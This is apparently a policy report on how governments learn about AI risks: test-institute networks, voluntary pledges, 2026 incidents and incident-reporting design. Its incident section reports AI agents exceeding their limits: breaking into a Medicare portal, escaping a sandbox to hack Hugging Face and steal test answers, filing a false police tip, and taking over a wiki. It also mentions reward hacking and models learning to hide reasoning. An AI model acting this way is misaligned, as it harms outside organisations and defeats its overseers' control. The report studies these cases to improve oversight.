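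AISI and its American counterpart got different results when they tested o1's hacking skills in 2024. A third government reading both results would need to know how much of the difference came from the choice of challenges and how much from the way each institute ran the model.

Members have also run joint exercises. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission or confidential information. Such exercises train testers and show where their methods differ, but they reveal little about the unreleased models that worry governments most.

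There is no public sign that the network circulates confidential results. AISI and CAISI have published joint assessments, but did that work between themselves. An institute that tests a model under a developer's confidentiality terms probably cannot pass the results to the nine other members. Membership therefore gives Kenya better ways to test models, but no access to models it could not already use.

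The members are also discussing how much to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute would still withhold hazardous test questions and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. An agency could usefully ask itself the same questions before requesting information from a company.

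### The case for public promises

Defenders of pledges and forums can point to their reach. Developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the Seoul pledge, and none of these developers has a publicly known testing agreement with AISI or CAISI. No country negotiating alone has brought together such a group. Pledges and forums also establish common terms, so an official who asks two companies for the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release can expect both to recognise the question.

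A public promise also gives outsiders something to hold a company to. When British lawmakers criticised Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, they could accuse it of breaking its word, which is a stronger complaint than that it should have published more. Lawmakers have since built on the voluntary frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send theirs to the AI Office. Governments might have struggled to write those rules if companies had not already shown that they could produce such documents.

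The same history is part of the argument for the 2026 accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If Amodei is right, a later law could require the auditors' reports to go to an agency, and the companies would already have auditors in place.

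Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can give the impression that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Their scores don't show how often this happens, because they measure what companies were doing by the end of 2024, not what they would have done without the pledge. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean the pledges reflected good behaviour more than they caused it.

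These tools have given governments very little information about model capabilities. The pledges have led companies to publish many policies, but no test result is publicly known to have reached a government because of a pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US institute access to their models through separate agreements that specified an agency and a purpose. The pledges may have made those agreements easier to sign.

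### The five tests

These sources give governments little specific information. Pledges and frameworks describe what a company intends to do, and the OECD's questions cover the company's procedures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may exchange details of particular flaws, but governments are not known to receive them.

Officials can check whether a framework exists or whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they generally cannot tell from these documents whether the controls work. The network's methods help institutes check one another's tests if they can get access to the model.

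Pledges and questionnaires rarely provide timely information because they are not tied to model releases. At their December 2026 meeting with the task force, the accord's signatories set dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, but none for reporting findings. A warning shared through the Forum could arrive quickly, but it would go to other companies.

An agency that follows the field learns almost nothing new from what companies publish under these schemes. Smaller governments may benefit more, since a common questionnaire saves them from approaching each developer.

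Legislators have turned parts of the pledges into law, and campaigners and members of parliament have used the pledges to criticise companies. They were responding to the promises themselves or to missing information. No government is publicly known to have changed a decision because of something it learned about a model's capabilities through a pledge, the OECD questionnaire or the Forum.

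## Incidents that governments learned of late

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta interfered with outside websites and computer systems without permission, and the companies had to decide whom to tell and how soon. When disclosure is voluntary, companies have more reason to withhold this kind of news than a benchmark score, because sharing it invites lawsuits, bad press and new laws. An Australian government agency and an American police department were among those affected. Neither had noticed anything, and each heard from the developer 11 to 12 weeks after the event.

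The time between an incident and the affected party learning of it consists of a detection delay, which lasts until the company finds out, and a reporting delay, which lasts from then until the company tells them. A company can shorten the detection delay only by monitoring its models better, but it can end the reporting delay by calling the affected party.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent without the public models' usual safeguards to research medical spending. On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released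 in November at a senator's request.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" through which an OpenAI model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or passwords. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

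Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, its staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

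Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the hack on September 24. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox, ordered an urgent review, and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported OpenAI's apology five days later.

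OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the breach and Albanese's announcement, and the Australian government for the other 14. OpenAI's choice of channel probably added to the government's delay. Its email read like an outside researcher's report of a possible bug, and Services Australia handled it as one, although an intrusion had already happened. The flaw was still there in mid-September, so the reporting delay meant that for at least 29 days OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner was unaware of.

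### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On July 18 the model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached a homicide investigator.

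Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on September 28. It notified them on October 7 and published a report two days later. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency.

The police objected to "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". Of the 81 days, detection took 72 and reporting nine, so Anthropic's main failure was in monitoring. The police would almost certainly never have discovered the incident if Anthropic had not told them, because no officer had reason to suspect that a language model had written one of the tips. For the same reason, they could have inferred nothing if the company had stayed silent.

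### Tests that reached outside systems

The most serious case began on the weekend of July 11. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when they escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

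Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the attackers on July 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI confirmed this to Hugging Face only that week. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity but did not say when, so its announcement doesn't show how much of the ten days passed before the team detected it.

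OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor Irregular had left the connection open. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

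Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27 and went public on July 30. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September it disclosed a fourth case after a much wider search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta had reported its own incident by August 6. Mascellino mentions it briefly and doesn't say when it happened.

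Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, and it had a routine for disclosing those. It treated the wiki takeover, SiliconANGLE reports, as another example of misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend), which neither OpenAI nor the industry had a standard for reporting.

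This weakens the case for relying on companies' goodwill. The July disclosures came after a victim had detected and announced an attack. Anthropic's earliest incident was about three months old by then, and the company looked for it only because of what had happened at OpenAI.

### Where the time went

| Incident | Company knew | Affected party told | Detection delay | Reporting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
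| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Claude's false tip in Philadelphia, July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems, from April | July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached) | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, around July 11 | Unclear | Around July 21 | Unclear | Unclear (about 10 days in all) |

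In every case where the dates allow a comparison, detection took, or may have taken, longer than reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. A company that checks a random 5% of its runs and recognises every intrusion it sees would have a 5% chance of finding an incident confined to one run and about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding one spread over four. It would have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of missing all six runs. Anthropic has since built a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

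Companies have more direct control over the reporting delay, and OpenAI's record on this in the Medicare case is clearly worse than Anthropic's. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a two-line warning before finishing its review, though it could reply that it was working through billions of runs and needed to establish the facts first. The company sent its email three days after Fortune's article about its silence over the wiki. That timing suggests bad publicity played a part, though OpenAI may already have been preparing the notice.

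### Who heard first

The public record does not show whether AISI or CAISI heard of any of these incidents before the public did, though their testing agreements would seem to make them the natural agencies to tell first. AISI had measured the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved at Hugging Face, to carry out long attacks, and OpenAI cited that work in its disclosure. Sandle interviewed Britain's AI minister about AISI's access within days of the July disclosures, and Gold later covered the incidents and CAISI's agreements together, but neither reported any advance notice. The July accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic mention notifying affected companies but do not mention notifying any government.

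The European Commission is the only public body known to have had early warning of the July incidents. It had no agreement to test the companies' models, but it was days away from gaining the power to fine them. One example can't establish why the Commission had early warning, but it fits the view that companies report bad news first to an authority that could punish them for hiding it.

Officials get less information when they ask after an incident. On August 10, US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the incidents disclosed in July and requested the logs. OpenAI replied on August 31, and Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 19 days. Casar had asked only about incidents he had heard of, which limits any inquiry of this kind.

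### How aviation collects bad news

American aviation has had a system for voluntarily reporting safety problems since the 1970s. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake but narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

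The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that might punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. The arrangement is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers send NASA reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. Analysts read each report and may call the sender for more information. NASA then removes names and other identifying details, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender and keeps no copy of it. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and adds many of the anonymized reports to a public database.

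The FAA pays for the system but doesn't see who reported what, and its rules bar it from using the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it. But it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the event or of learning of it and has no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

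NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes in roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. The reports are good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is. People choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. Airline pilots file far more reports than most other groups, and NASA does not verify each account. If reports of a confusing runway sign double, the sign may be causing more trouble, or more pilots may have heard that others are reporting it.

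### What would carry over to AI developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It treats who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and how reporting is enforced as separate choices.

Anonymity is the feature of aviation incident reporting that is hardest to carry over to AI developers. An unnamed pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands. If only six developers could have had a certain kind of incident, a reader with no other clues has a one-in-six chance of guessing the company, and readers usually have other clues. For example, anyone who had followed the news in July could have identified the company whose models attacked a model-sharing site, even if a report had left out its name.

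The aviation system takes reports from individuals, who are harder to identify than companies. With a similar system for AI, the OpenAI staff who knew about the wiki could have gone to a body like NASA instead of a news agency. But if only 20 people knew of an incident, their employer could narrow the source of a report to those 20. They would need protection from their employer, which the aviation scheme doesn't offer because it waives only the FAA's penalties.

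The waiver is the other difficulty. Pilots value it because the FAA can take away their licences, but AISI and CAISI have no penalties to waive. Developers fear lawsuits, lost contracts or export-control orders. Hutchinson reports that a nonprofit group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case the company calls "completely without merit". A promise from a test institute would not stop such a suit. Legislation could, but it would also take a remedy away from victims.

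The aviation scheme also wouldn't cover the worst cases. NASA's protection excludes accidents and crimes, and the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches resemble those more than near misses.

The design fits near misses best. Anthropic volunteered several in its August account. Its models had exploited faults in test environments without compromising anything outside them. Some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Other developers may well have the same problems. A neutral body that collected such reports from all of them could notice a shared problem before it caused harm. It would hear from only a few companies, but their billions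 of runs would probably give it enough material.

The ten-day limit could be applied unchanged. If the count started when each company learned of its incident, Anthropic would have met the limit in the Philadelphia case with a day to spare, and OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case by at least 19 days.

### Reports that the law now requires

Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach of a statistics portal probably falls outside it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents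 to the AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

Internal models, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal, are another gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European laws in mind, applies the company's risk assessments to externally deployed models but to internal ones only in some cases.

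A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI could have been unaware of the Medicare breach for 54 days and still met a 15-day deadline. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor for incidents, because a company that doesn't look for them will have none to report.

### The five tests

The information came late but was specific. OpenAI listed what its agent had read and created on the Medicare server, and Anthropic gave the police the date and wording of the tip.

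It was also unusually easy to check, because the traces were on the affected party's own systems. Services Australia confirmed the flaw with its own testers, and the Philadelphia police found the tip in the website's records. Neither agency could check whether the company had found every incident that concerned it, and Casar did not get the logs that might have helped.

All of the information came too late for the people affected. Services Australia could still fix the flaw, but only after 83 days in which someone more dangerous might have used it.

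The breach was news to both agencies, and probably to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

Governments acted on this information faster than on most test results. Services Australia secured its portal, and Albanese ordered a review meant to inform AI legislation in 2027. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.
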